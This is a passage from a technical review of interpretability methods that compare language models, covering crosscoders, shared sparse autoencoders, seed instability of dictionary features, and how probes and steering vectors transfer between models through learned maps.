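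To test whether the shared part of the dictionary aligns the two models, the researchers used it to translate three persona vectors from Llama to Qwen. These are steering vectors that make Llama evil, sycophantic or prone to invent facts. For each one, they found the ten shared features whose Llama vectors had the highest cosines with it, averaged those features' Qwen vectors, weighted by the cosines, and rescaled the result to the length of the original vector. Qwen gave replies much like Llama's when steered with the translated vectors, including invented Nobel Prize winners.

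No single feature had a cosine above 0.38 with any of the vectors, so the translation depended on combining features. If the ten features for sycophancy were perpendicular, they would account for about 62% of that vector's squared length. Some features seem unrelated to the behaviour, such as corporate language and numbered lists among those for inventing facts. The test is good evidence that the shared features carry usable information across the two models, though it consists of sample replies without success rates. It provides no evidence that the features labelled exclusive are absent from the other model.

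### Testing exclusivity with another fitted map

For that, Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score:

1. Fit an affine map between the two models' activations, without using the crosscoder.
2. Use it to translate the feature's vector into the other model's space.
3. Steer each model with its own version of the vector, at strengths from 0 to 10, on open prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
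4. Have a language model rate how similar the two effects are, from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means the feature's effect didn't transfer at all. The dedicated crosscoder's exclusive features scored 5 more often than the features that leaned most towards one model in the standard crosscoder, many of which scored 1. All the ideological features described above scored 5.

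Fitting the map separately removes one kind of circularity, because errors in the dictionary can't affect it. But the test still uses a map fitted to shared inputs to decide where shared inputs fail to relate the models. The map and the crosscoder both need correctly paired activations, a linear relation and texts that cover the feature. If any of these is missing, the crosscoder may place a shared feature in an exclusive part, and the map may also fail to transfer it. Features that are rare in the fitting texts are especially at risk, because errors along their directions add little to the total error. A score of 5 therefore shows that this map failed to transfer the feature, but doesn't identify the cause.

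A random sample of features with perfect scores suggests that this happens often. The Llama sample includes features for hiking trails, severe winter weather and the small connecting words in descriptions of database queries. The Qwen sample includes features for leap-year calculations and instructions for installing software on Linux. Both models very likely have all of these concepts.

The published formula may add another error. It translates a feature's vector d into Wd + b, where b is the affine map's constant. But a constant added to every activation doesn't affect the changes that steering makes, so the translation should be Wd. In the toy case, (1, 0) in model A should become (2, 1) in the affine version of model B, but the formula gives (12, 1). If the code follows the formula, every translated vector contains the same extra b, which could push the second model towards similar output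 whatever the feature. In the published examples, Qwen repeated "the user is the user" both when steered with a translated Llama feature for floating islands and when steered with one for legal time limits. Strong steering often makes models repeat themselves, so these examples don't prove that b is the cause. It would be easy to check by rerunning the test without b.

Jiralerspong and Bricken use "exclusive" to mean that Qwen has a direction with no linear counterpart in Llama, not that Llama lacks the concept. Even this narrower claim requires a map known to work for similar features. They could test the map on shared features that are as rare as the exclusive ones and report how often those transfer.

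### One dictionary for four models

Ognev and colleagues look for what models share instead of how they differ. They measured token alignment between four models of about a billion parameters each, and their SharedSAE is one dictionary of 32,768 features for those four models. A crosscoder computes a single strength for each feature from both models together, so it can't show whether the two models activate the feature on the same tokens. SharedSAE gives each model its own encoder, decoder and feature strengths.

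During training, each model's encoder computes the strengths of 32,768 features for the same piece of text. The method scales each model's list of strengths to length one, so that a model with very large activations can't dominate, and adds up the lists. The 128 features with the highest totals become active in all four models, but each model keeps its own strengths for them. In half of the training steps, the method instead selects the features for all four using one randomly chosen model's strengths. The loss includes the errors in reconstructing each model's activations from its own strengths and from those of each other model.

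When each model selects features alone, the shared dictionary explains an average of 80.3% of the variation in its activations. Four separate sparse autoencoders explain 83.1%, so the shared dictionary explains 96.6% as much as they do. A standard crosscoder trained on the same models explained 57.4%, mainly because it reconstructed Gemma badly.

### Whether the sharing is found or imposed

Training forces the four models to use the same features on the same tokens, so their agreement during joint selection proves little. Suppose a feature is active on the same 1% of tokens in two models, but its strengths on those tokens are unrelated, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in each model. Over all tokens, the strengths still have a correlation of about 0.80, because both are zero on the other 99%.

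The better test is to select features separately for each model, as in actual use, so that nothing forces a feature to be active in two models at once. Ognev and colleagues compared their method with SPARC, an earlier shared dictionary, using the median correlation of a feature's strengths across models.

| Dictionary | Joint selection | Each model alone |
|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE | 0.90 | 0.79 |
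| SPARC | 0.94 | 0.00 |

SPARC does slightly better under joint selection, but its typical feature has no correlation when the models select separately. Joint selection can therefore give the wrong ranking.

The four models also shared many features for a given token when each model's features were selected independently. Of the 128 features selected for each model, an average of 59 were common to all four, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Those 59 explained 72.5% of the variation, and the rest added only about eight percentage points.

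This test doesn't remove the influence of training, because the encoders learned to agree before they were separated. In a smaller experiment, Ognev and colleagues removed the loss for reconstructing one model from another, and the median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70. The share of one model's variation that the dictionary explained from another model's strengths fell from 60% to 4%. But each model's reconstruction from its own strengths only fell from 94.5% to 94.3% of what separate dictionaries achieved.

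Much of the sharing therefore comes from the extra loss, since training produces far less without it, but adding the loss barely worsens the reconstructions. Many dictionaries seem to describe each model about equally well, and the extra loss selects ones whose features line up across models. If the models had little in common, forcing their features to line up should have made the reconstructions much worse.

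In a further test, Ognev and colleagues froze the four original encoders and decoders and trained only a new encoder and decoder for Qwen3.5-2B, which has a different architecture. When the new encoder selected the features, the reconstruction explained 97% as much variance as a separate dictionary trained for that model. The new model's feature strengths correlated with those of the original models about as well as the original models' strengths correlated with each other. Because an encoder applies a linear map and then sets negative values to zero, much of what the original models' features encode must be close to linearly readable from the new model's activations.

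Training never directly optimised the features' meanings, so they are a more independent test. Ognev and colleagues generated descriptions of the features and scored how clearly each description identified its feature, on a scale from 0 to 1. They kept the 17% of features whose description scored at least 0.9 in some model. These descriptions averaged 0.85 across all four models. The features' effects on output had a correlation of 0.48 between models, so the models have more in common in what activates a feature than in what the feature does.

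### The control that both methods need

Both methods depend on sparse autoencoders, which can produce different features even for a single model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

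By this standard, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of one run's features appeared in no other run. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a feature can be interpretable without being reproducible.

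A researcher who trained one dictionary on each of two models could therefore find no match for 70% of the features, even if the models were identical. Ognev and colleagues measured a similar effect with correlations. The best matches between dictionaries trained separately on different models had a median correlation of 0.45, compared with only 0.77 for two dictionaries trained on the same Qwen model. So a substantial part of the apparent difference between models comes from the dictionaries.

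Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap between seeds, while longer training increased it. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK ones, which keep a fixed number of features for each activation. This complicates the choice of penalty, because L1 made shared features look exclusive to one model in Minder and colleagues' crosscoders.

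Any claim about exclusive features therefore needs a baseline with a known right answer. One option is to give a crosscoder the same model on both sides, with one copy's activations randomly rotated, so that any exclusive feature it finds is false. This wouldn't test the exclusivity score, because a linear map between the copies would be exact and every feature would transfer. Two training runs of one model design would test the score better, since the resulting models should have few real differences but no exact map between them. SharedSAE's features need to be compared across seeds. Ognev and colleagues report nearly equal explained variance across three seeds, but two dictionaries can explain the same variance with different features.

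### Unstable features in stable subspaces

Features that disappear when the seed changes aren't necessarily noise. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in other runs, counting a match when the cosine similarity was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared about 75% of the time. Most features reappeared in almost every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

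Removing unstable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable features. The descriptions of unstable features also tended to involve surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable features.

But the unstable features of one run spanned nearly the same subspace as those of another. Suppose, for example, that one dictionary has the features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. No cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so none of the features match under the 0.7 rule. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space and differ only in the directions they use to describe it.

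The result is weaker than it may sound, because the unstable features have an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, and any two subspaces that large overlap a lot. Still, the Llama and Qwen comparison shows what such a division might look like in practice. With one seed, Qwen's exclusive part had separate features for Taiwan and Hong Kong. With another, a single feature covered Taiwan, Tibet, the Dalai Lama, the Tiananmen protests and Chinese dissidents. In their summary, Jiralerspong and Bricken count the Taiwan feature as missing from that second run, though the broader feature clearly covered Taiwan.

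### What a missing feature can mean

The hiking feature might have scored as perfectly exclusive to Llama because Qwen's dictionary divides outdoor topics differently, so that several of its features together do what Llama's one feature does. Qwen might also represent hiking more weakly, or in a way that no linear map captures. Or the text might have mentioned hiking trails too rarely for the map to learn their direction. These explanations are all more likely than Qwen having no direction for hiking trails.

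Training a probe directly on Qwen's activations would rule out several of these. The probe would predict how strongly Llama's hiking feature is active at each token in held-out texts that often mention hiking. If it succeeds, the information is linearly present in Qwen, and the mismatch comes from the dictionary or the map. If it fails while a probe trained the same way on another Llama run succeeds, the feature is much more likely to be a real difference. Latent scaling can't replace this test because it compares one model's vector directly with the other's activations, which requires common coordinates.

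Each method can find only differences that appear in its training text. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens appears only about 100 times in Jiralerspong and Bricken's 100 million pairs from web pages and chat logs, so a dictionary with limited space is unlikely to include it. Sinha and colleagues trained their crosscoders only on the final prompt token of examples from one preference data set, so their results describe model differences only at that position in that kind of text. Ognev and colleagues used only English educational web pages, so their results can't establish whether the models share features for other languages.

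Too little text can also make shared features look specific to one model. Using a sample of 20,000 tokens, Ognev and colleagues classified a feature as specific if only one model selected it on at least 0.1% of tokens. When they extended the sample to 100,000 tokens, only 22% of these features were still specific. Another 36% were shared, and the rest fell below the threshold in every model.

The choice of tokens matters as much as the topic. In Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the template tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at those tokens alone recovered at least as much chat behaviour as adding the more chat-specific half of the features. Jiralerspong and Bricken's token alignment skips special markers, so their comparisons exclude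 many of the positions where much of the effect of chat training is concentrated, at least in Gemma.

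## Carrying probes and steering vectors from one model to another

The fourth premise is that whatever researchers carry across a map keeps its meaning. They can test this by mapping a probe or steering vector from one model to another and checking whether it still works. As the toy case showed, probes and steering vectors need different mapping rules, because a probe reads an activation and a steering vector changes one.

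### The two transfer rules

Suppose one affine map predicts model B's activations from model A's, h_B ≈ Mh_A + b, and another predicts A's from B's, h_A ≈ Nh_B + c.

A steering vector δ moves A's activation from h_A to h_A + δ. The forward map sends these two activations to points that differ by Mδ, because the constant b cancels, as it does in the exclusivity test. The steering vector in B is therefore Mδ.

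A probe w gives each of A's activations the score w·h_A. To get this score from B's activation, we substitute the reverse map:

w·h_A ≈ w·(Nh_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c.

The probe in B is therefore Nᵀw. The last term is the same for every input, so it doesn't change how the probe ranks them.

For example, let M be diag(4, 1), which multiplies the first number by 4 and leaves the second unchanged. Then N is diag(1/4, 1), and the probe (1, 1) becomes (1/4, 1). Applying the steering rule to the probe would give (4, 1) instead.

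| Activation in A | Score in A | Activation in B | Score in B, probe rule | Score in B, steering rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (4, 0) | 1 | 16 |
| (0, 3) | 3 | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 |

The wrong rule reverses the order of the two inputs. In A's numbers, it computes 16x + y instead of x + y, so the carried probe depends mostly on the first number. The opposite mistake similarly distorts steering, because adding (1/4, 1) to B's activation corresponds to adding (1/16, 1) in A, which barely changes the first number.

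If the map is a rotation Q, the reverse map is Qᵀ, whose transpose is Q. Both rules then multiply by Q, so it doesn't matter which one a researcher uses.

In practice, N is not the inverse of M. No inverse exists if the models have different widths, and regression also shrinks its predictions when the fit is imperfect. If two variables with variance one have a correlation of 0.7, the best prediction of each is 0.7 times the other, so predicting the second from the first and then mapping that prediction back gives 0.49 times the original value.

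We also have reason to expect probes to transfer better than steering vectors. Using the same regression to predict A's probe scores from B's activations gives exactly the carried probe Nᵀw. The probe therefore works if B contains linear information about that one score, even if the map predicts everything else in A badly. A carried steering vector works only if the map is right about every part of B's activation that affects the later layers.

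### The best probe is not the best steering vector

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested both kinds of transfer between the same models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. They used one layer in each model, about 44% of the way up, and read the activation at the last token of each text.

They began by comparing directions within each model. The simplest direction for a concept is the mean difference Δμ between texts with and without it, which Kim and Han also used. Sadeghi and Becker compared it with a family of directions,

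(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Σ is the covariance of activations within each class. A small λ reduces the weight on directions in which texts of the same class vary a lot. As λ grows, the direction approaches Δμ.

Suppose the class averages differ by (1, 1), and activations within each class have a standard deviation of 10 on the first axis and 1 on the second. The mean difference makes a poor probe, with an AUROC of about 0.56, because the variation on the first axis is much larger than the difference between the classes. Dividing each entry of the mean difference by the variance on that axis gives (0.01, 1), which raises the AUROC to 0.76.

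In all three models, the best probes for truthfulness (true and false answers to the TruthfulQA questions) and sentiment (positive and negative Yelp reviews) had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But steering worked best with directions nearer the mean difference. When Sadeghi and Becker chose strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount, a near-optimal truthfulness probe had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect on the model's preference for true answers.

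A good probe may not steer a model when added to its activations, even in the original model. So Sadeghi and Becker carried a good probe and the mean difference over separately.

### Six transfers between three models

They fitted the maps by ridge regression on 12,800 neutral texts made from 6,400 encyclopedia sentences, each used once in full and once cut in half. The fitting did not use the concept texts or their labels.

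For probes, the score is the carried probe's AUROC minus 0.5, divided by the same difference for the target model's own probe. For steering, it is the effect of the carried mean difference divided by the effect of the target's own. "Fit" is the share of variation in the target's activations that the forward map explains on held-out text.

| From → to | Fit, neutral text | Fit, truth texts | Truth probe | Truth steering | Fit, reviews | Sentiment probe | Sentiment steering |
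|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Llama → Gemma | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Qwen → Llama | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma → Llama | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

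Carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's above-chance performance, and carried steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the target vector's effect. The probe did better than the steering vector in 11 of the 12 comparisons. These results are surprisingly good for a map that explains as little as 13% of the variation on the relevant texts.

Fit also poorly predicted which transfers would work. For truthfulness, the map from Llama to Gemma had the best fit and the worst steering, while the map from Gemma to Qwen had the worst fit and the best steering. A map can explain a lot of variation by mapping a few dominant directions accurately, even if the concept doesn't depend on them.

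Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance to count a ratio of at least 0.8 as strong sharing and one below 0.5 as weak sharing. By those rules, nine of the 12 results were inconclusive, mostly because the steering ratio fell between the two thresholds. Truthfulness carried from Llama to Gemma counted as sharing the probe but not the steering vector. Sentiment carried into Qwen from either of the other models counted as sharing both. Sadeghi and Becker describe the advantage of probes as a tendency in three models, which seems right, particularly since Gemma is in eight of the 12 results.

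The gap between probes and steering is also smaller than it appears in the table. AUROC can't exceed 1, so a probe that starts near 1 can lose a lot of separation before its AUROC falls much. Sadeghi and Becker therefore also measured the distance between the two classes' average scores in standard deviations. Carried probes kept 65% to 79% of that distance. By this measure, probes still did better than steering in all six truthfulness comparisons, but in only three of the six sentiment comparisons.

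Some of the steering loss may come from the maps rather than the models. The maps were fitted on encyclopedia sentences but had to work on questions and reviews, and their fit fell from 0.48–0.70 on neutral text to 0.13–0.47 on the concept texts. For this reason, Sadeghi and Becker say that their experiment couldn't have established that a pair of models shares neither direction. Refitting the maps on unlabelled questions and reviews would easily show how much of the loss disappears.

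### What happens with the wrong rule

Sadeghi and Becker also swapped the two rules. Probes carried into Gemma with the steering rule kept between −10% and 17% of their above-chance performance, compared with 86% to 91% with the correct rule. Gemma's mean differences, carried into Llama and Qwen with the probe rule, had between −13% and 7% of the normal steering effect, compared with 62% to 81% with the correct rule. Using the wrong rule was therefore much more damaging than using an inaccurate map.

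They also fitted a rotation on the same neutral texts. It carried probes about as well as the regression did in 10 of the 12 cases. In the other two, where sentiment probes were carried into Gemma, the rotation kept 57% and 76%, while the regression kept 86% and 91%. They didn't test rotations for steering.

Gemma's geometry seems to cause most of these problems. Its own mean differences were poor probes (AUROC 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment) but worked for steering. The sentiment vectors carried from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector, yet they had 72% and 70% of its steering effect. Most of the length of Gemma's vector apparently lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment. This supports the idea that uneven geometry explains Gemma's odd results in anchor coordinates, although Kim and Han tested an earlier generation of the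 model. It also shows why a low cosine between two models' directions is weak evidence that they represent a concept differently.

### Pairing words by their effect on the output

Murphy and Brostow report much closer agreement, but they pair vectors that describe how a word's probability responds to changes in the activation, rather than activations for the same text.

They get these vectors from a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Here the inputs are the entries of an activation at some layer, and the outputs are the entries of the model's final activation, at the same position or later. If J is this matrix, averaged over many texts, and u is a word's unembedding, the word's vector is

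v = Jᵀu.

If a small increase in the first entry of the activation raises the score for "dog" three times as much as the same increase in the second, the vector v for "dog" points along (3, 1). Among all small changes of a given size, a change along v raises the word's score the most.

Each word therefore has one vector in each model, and the two form a pair. The method requires texts only to compute the average Jacobian. Murphy and Brostow avoided tokenizer mismatches by keeping only words that are a single token in all five model families they studied. Of the 40,000 most frequent English words, 13,369 met their conditions.

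For each of 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, they fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others:

1. Rotate model A's vector for a held-out word, such as "dog", into model B.
2. Add it to B's activations and record how the probabilities of 2,499 other words change.
3. Do the same with B's own vector for "dog".
4. Compute the rank correlation between the two sets of changes.

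This is a demanding test, because the carried vector has to reproduce side effects, such as raising "puppy" more than "carburetor".

| Map | Correlation halfway up | Correlation in late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation after whitening each model | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| General linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The result that a rotation recovers 92% of the best linear map's steering is a ratio of two correlations, 0.72 to 0.78. It doesn't mean that the carried vector has 92% of the effect of B's own vector. For the target word itself, the rotation did at least as well as the linear map. Halfway up the network, it made the target word B's top prediction 95.5% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the linear map and 98.2% for B's own vector.

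The general map mostly adds a correction for uneven scale, since whitening each model separately closes nearly all of the gap. Gemma-3 was again the outlier. The arrangement of its word vectors had a similarity of only 0.66 to 0.71 with those of other families, measured by a corrected version of CKA, compared with an average of 0.78 over all pairs. It was also the only family whose word vectors had outlier coordinates (single entries that vary far more than the rest), though seven of the 17 models had them in late-layer activations. Removing the ten largest directions made the rotation slightly worse, so a few extreme entries don't explain the rotation's shortfall.

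### Why the two studies differ

Murphy and Brostow's test is more favourable than Sadeghi and Becker's. Murphy and Brostow fitted and tested their map on words, so the fitting set covered the kind of direction the test needed, whereas Sadeghi and Becker fitted theirs on encyclopedia sentences and tested it on truth and sentiment. The Jacobian lens also selects directions that affect the output, while an ordinary activation contains much that doesn't.

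Some of the agreement may come from the output vocabulary. When Murphy and Brostow gave ten models random weights in every layer but kept their trained unembeddings, the similarity between the models' word vectors fell only from 0.78 to 0.57. Language models all learn which words can replace each other, so we would expect their unembeddings to be similarly arranged. The trained layers clearly add to the similarity, but they don't account for all of it.

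Murphy and Brostow's results for behaviours were much closer to Sadeghi and Becker's than their results for words were. They took steering vectors for seven personality traits from four instruction-tuned models and transferred them using rotations fitted on the activations for 6,000 words. The transferred vectors shifted every testable trait in the right direction, but their effect averaged only 57% of that of the receiving model's own vector.

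Comparing a rotation only with the best linear map can also hide a large loss. Murphy and Brostow mapped word vectors between language models and image classifiers that had never seen text. In both directions, the rotation achieved about 85% of the linear map's effect. But it achieved only 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors in the image classifiers, and 20% in the language models. Both maps therefore lost most of the effect.

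Even a vector carried over perfectly wouldn't guarantee that the two models behave identically. When Murphy and Brostow steered two language models towards the same word, each with its own vector, the correlation between their side effects was only about 0.44 to 0.51. A vector carried from model A to model B can therefore do what B's own "dog" vector does and still have rather different side effects from those it had in A.

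Reusing their maps also requires care, because word vectors from the Jacobian lens are sensitivities and so transform like probes under a change of coordinates. A general linear map fitted to these vectors is suitable for carrying others of the same kind, but applying it to an ordinary difference between activations would repeat the diag(4, 1) mistake. A rotation avoids this problem.

### Borrowing labels from another model

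In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) used shared inputs to transfer a whole set of labels to new models. Their "Concept Atlas" is a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 labelled features. They ran 500,000 text sequences through Gemma and each new model, kept the highest value of every feature or unit in each sequence, and fitted a map between the results. This avoids matching tokens but discards where in the text a feature was active.

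A user picks atlas features for a concept, such as deception, and the map turns them into a vector in the new model. The vector's entries rank the model's units by how closely they match the concept, and adding the vector to the activations steers the model.

The researchers ran the ranking test on 454 units from one layer of Llama, having already checked what each unit meant. For each unit, they ran texts about its concept through Gemma, carried the average feature pattern to Llama and looked for the unit in the resulting ranking. With a rotation, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.97, so the right unit nearly always came first. With linear regression, it was 0.03.

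The result is weaker for single labels. Puri and colleagues carried over one atlas feature at a time and tested whether the carried vector picked out the texts that activated the feature in Gemma. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.86, but average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, was only 0.36 to 0.49, compared with 0.05 by chance. Averaging over many texts can identify a unit reliably even though individual features transfer only roughly.

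The rotation also worked for steering. At Llama's layer 19, it closed 43% of the gap between the unsteered rate of on-topic text and 100%. Steering several layers at once closed 85%, while random directions closed 3% or less. These results cover only ten concepts and use the best of several steering strengths.

The comparison between methods is slightly unfair to regression. Puri and colleagues use the same carried vector for reading and steering, which is correct only for a rotation, so they must be applying the wrong rule to regression in one of the two uses. This can't fully explain regression's poor results, because it did badly at both.

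Sadeghi and Becker describe three other studies from 2025 that carried vectors between models with learned maps. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues) moved sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors between different sizes of the same model family. It used the same two transfer rules but trained the forward and reverse maps together so that each would undo the other. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues) and *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues) concentrated on steering vectors and, between them, covered transfer within and across families. Sadeghi and Becker object that these studies can't establish whether probes or steering vectors transfer better, because the last two didn't move both and Chen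 and colleagues tested probes and steering vectors on different pairs of models.

### What a working transfer proves

Probes and steering vectors often work when carried from one model to another. Research on model stitching gives good reasons for caution about inferring from this that the two models encode the same information.

In the usual test, researchers use a small linear layer to join the early layers of one network, the sender, to the late layers of another, the receiver. They train only that linear layer, usually so that the combined network gives the correct answers on some task. If the combined network is about as accurate as the receiver was alone, they call the two networks compatible at that point.

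Defenders of model stitching infer that two representations share information if they are compatible. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez et al., 2022) found that small image classifiers could be joined with high accuracy even in unexpected ways, such as from a late layer into a much earlier one. The paper still held that representations that serve similar purposes must encode similar information in some sense.

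Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built cases in which this inference fails. In one, the receiver had learned to recognise grey handwritten digits with 99% accuracy, and the sender had learned to recognise plain patches of colour. The researchers trained the linear layer to turn each colour into a digit, red into 0 for example. The combined network reached 100% accuracy at every layer they tried, even though none of its inputs contained a digit.

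They also got high accuracy without a sender. They drew one random vector for each class, added noise to make many examples, and trained a linear layer to feed them into an image classifier. From the third of six joining points onwards, accuracy was at least 96.6%, compared with 76.1% for the classifier on real photographs. In another test, they passed photographs from ten classes through an image classifier and into a birdsong recogniser, with one bird assigned to each class. When the two models were joined just before the last layer, the combination was right 88.4% of the time, while the recogniser's accuracy on actual birdsong was 78.0%.

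Smith and colleagues attribute this to clustering. If the sender puts each class in a tight cluster, ten classes behave almost like ten points. As with the perfect fits between unrelated models, a linear map in ten or more dimensions can send ten linearly independent points to any ten targets. Testing on new examples doesn't rule this out, because they fall into the same clusters. Consistent with this explanation, accuracy fell as the researchers added more noise to the clusters.

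One of their simplest experiments is perhaps the most worrying for anyone who wants to carry labels from one model to another. They cut one digit classifier in two and rejoined the halves with a linear layer trained on labels shifted by one, so that images of 0 were labeled 1 and images of 7 were labeled 8. When the cut was in the later layers, the rejoined network predicted the shifted labels about as well as the original network predicted the correct ones. The linear layer had changed the meaning of every class, even though both halves came from the same model.

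### Do these objections apply to carried probes?

The most extreme cases depend on training the map with task labels. Sadeghi and Becker trained their maps without labels for truth or sentiment, so the maps couldn't have learned to send true statements wherever Qwen's probe would classify them as true. Their results are therefore better evidence of shared structure than an ordinary stitching score.

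*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) had already recommended something similar: fit the joining layer to reproduce the receiver's activations on the same inputs, then test how well the combined network performs. A joining layer fitted this way is the same kind of map that researchers fit to paired activations. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from an untrained network as another useful control, to measure how much the joining layer can learn by itself.

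But matching activations doesn't solve the problem when two cues always occur together in the shared inputs, as in the earlier example of animals on grass. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) trained one classifier on ordinary small photographs and another on photographs containing a coloured pixel that indicated the class. Without the pixel, the second classifier did only slightly better than chance. Yet when the map was fitted on photographs with the pixel, the two networks seemed highly similar in the deep layers, even when the map was fitted only to match activations.

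Athanasiadis and colleagues accept Smith and colleagues' criticism and try to repair the method instead of abandoning it. Their test looks for inputs that the sender represents identically:

1. Start with random noise and adjust its pixels until the sender's activation nearly matches its activation for a real photograph.
2. Repeat this for every photograph used to fit the map.
3. Fit the map on these artificial images, using the receiver's own responses to them as the target.
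4. Test the combined network on real photographs.

If the receiver relies on the same cues as the sender, it should respond to the artificial image much as it does to the photograph, so the map should still work. Otherwise, it will respond differently to the two images, and the map will fail on real photographs.

With the repair, measured similarity in the deep layers fell to chance for the pixel classifier. For two ordinary classifiers trained from different random starts, it stayed above chance but below that of a network joined to itself. The repair therefore seems to correct the failure it was designed for.

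Athanasiadis and colleagues tested the method only on image classifiers, so it is less clear how far it extends. They also acknowledge that no independent measure of similarity exists to check the results against. Language models would be harder to test this way, because text consists of discrete tokens that can't be adjusted gradually like pixels. A more practical option is to write texts in which the suspected cues don't occur together, such as false statements in a confident, encyclopedic style.

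### How a carried concept can mislead

A carried probe may score well because it detects something correlated with the concept instead of the concept itself. Sadeghi and Becker's third concept, "unknown", is a plausible example. They trained a probe to identify questions for which a model gave no correct answer in six attempts. Carried to another model, the probe kept 89% to 96% of the target probe's above-chance performance, even though the sets of questions the models couldn't answer overlapped only moderately. The probe might be detecting how obscure a question's subject is, which would be similar for every model, and not whether a particular model can answer it. To separate the two, we could test the probe only on questions that one model answers correctly and the other doesn't.

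The same doubt applies to truthfulness. Sadeghi and Becker trained and tested those probes on questions from a single data set, and note that truthfulness probes often generalise poorly to others. If the Llama probe detects a habit of phrasing in TruthfulQA rather than truthfulness, a good map will transfer it to Qwen accurately, but the probe will still be mislabelled.

A feature's label may also not fit the matching unit in another model. Puri and colleagues took a Gemma feature labelled as dream-related and found its best match in each of three versions of Llama. In the base model, the matching unit responded to a sentence about how real dreams feel. In the instruction-tuned version, the example was about a hallucination caused by tiredness, and in the third it was about falling asleep on a plane. One example per unit is too few to judge, but "dreams" may be the wrong name for the last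 two. Anyone using transferred labels should first read the texts that most activate each unit in the new model.

Ridge regression can remove the concept from a carried vector, and this mistake is the hardest to notice. As explained earlier, it shrinks directions that the shared inputs barely cover. Many steering experiments then rescale the vector to a standard length, which makes the loss harder to see. Suppose a steering vector in A is (1, 5), where the second number represents the concept, and the map reduces that number to 0. The carried vector is (1, 0), and rescaling it pushes B strongly in an irrelevant direction. B's output changes, but the concept doesn't appear, so the researcher may conclude that B doesn't have it.

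Using the wrong rule can also lead someone to conclude that a model lacks a direction. For example, someone who had carried Gemma's truthfulness vector to Llama using only the probe rule would have reported that Llama lacks that direction.

Sadeghi and Becker could rule this out because they had also trained probes and computed steering vectors directly in each target model. That takes labelled data, which researchers often hope to avoid by transferring the vector. A check that needs no labels is to map the vector to B and back, which gives NMδ, and compare the result with δ. If little of δ remains, the maps have lost it, and the failed transfer is no evidence about B. If most of δ remains, the check is less informative, because two maps that both wrongly pair animals with grass would also return the vector almost unchanged.
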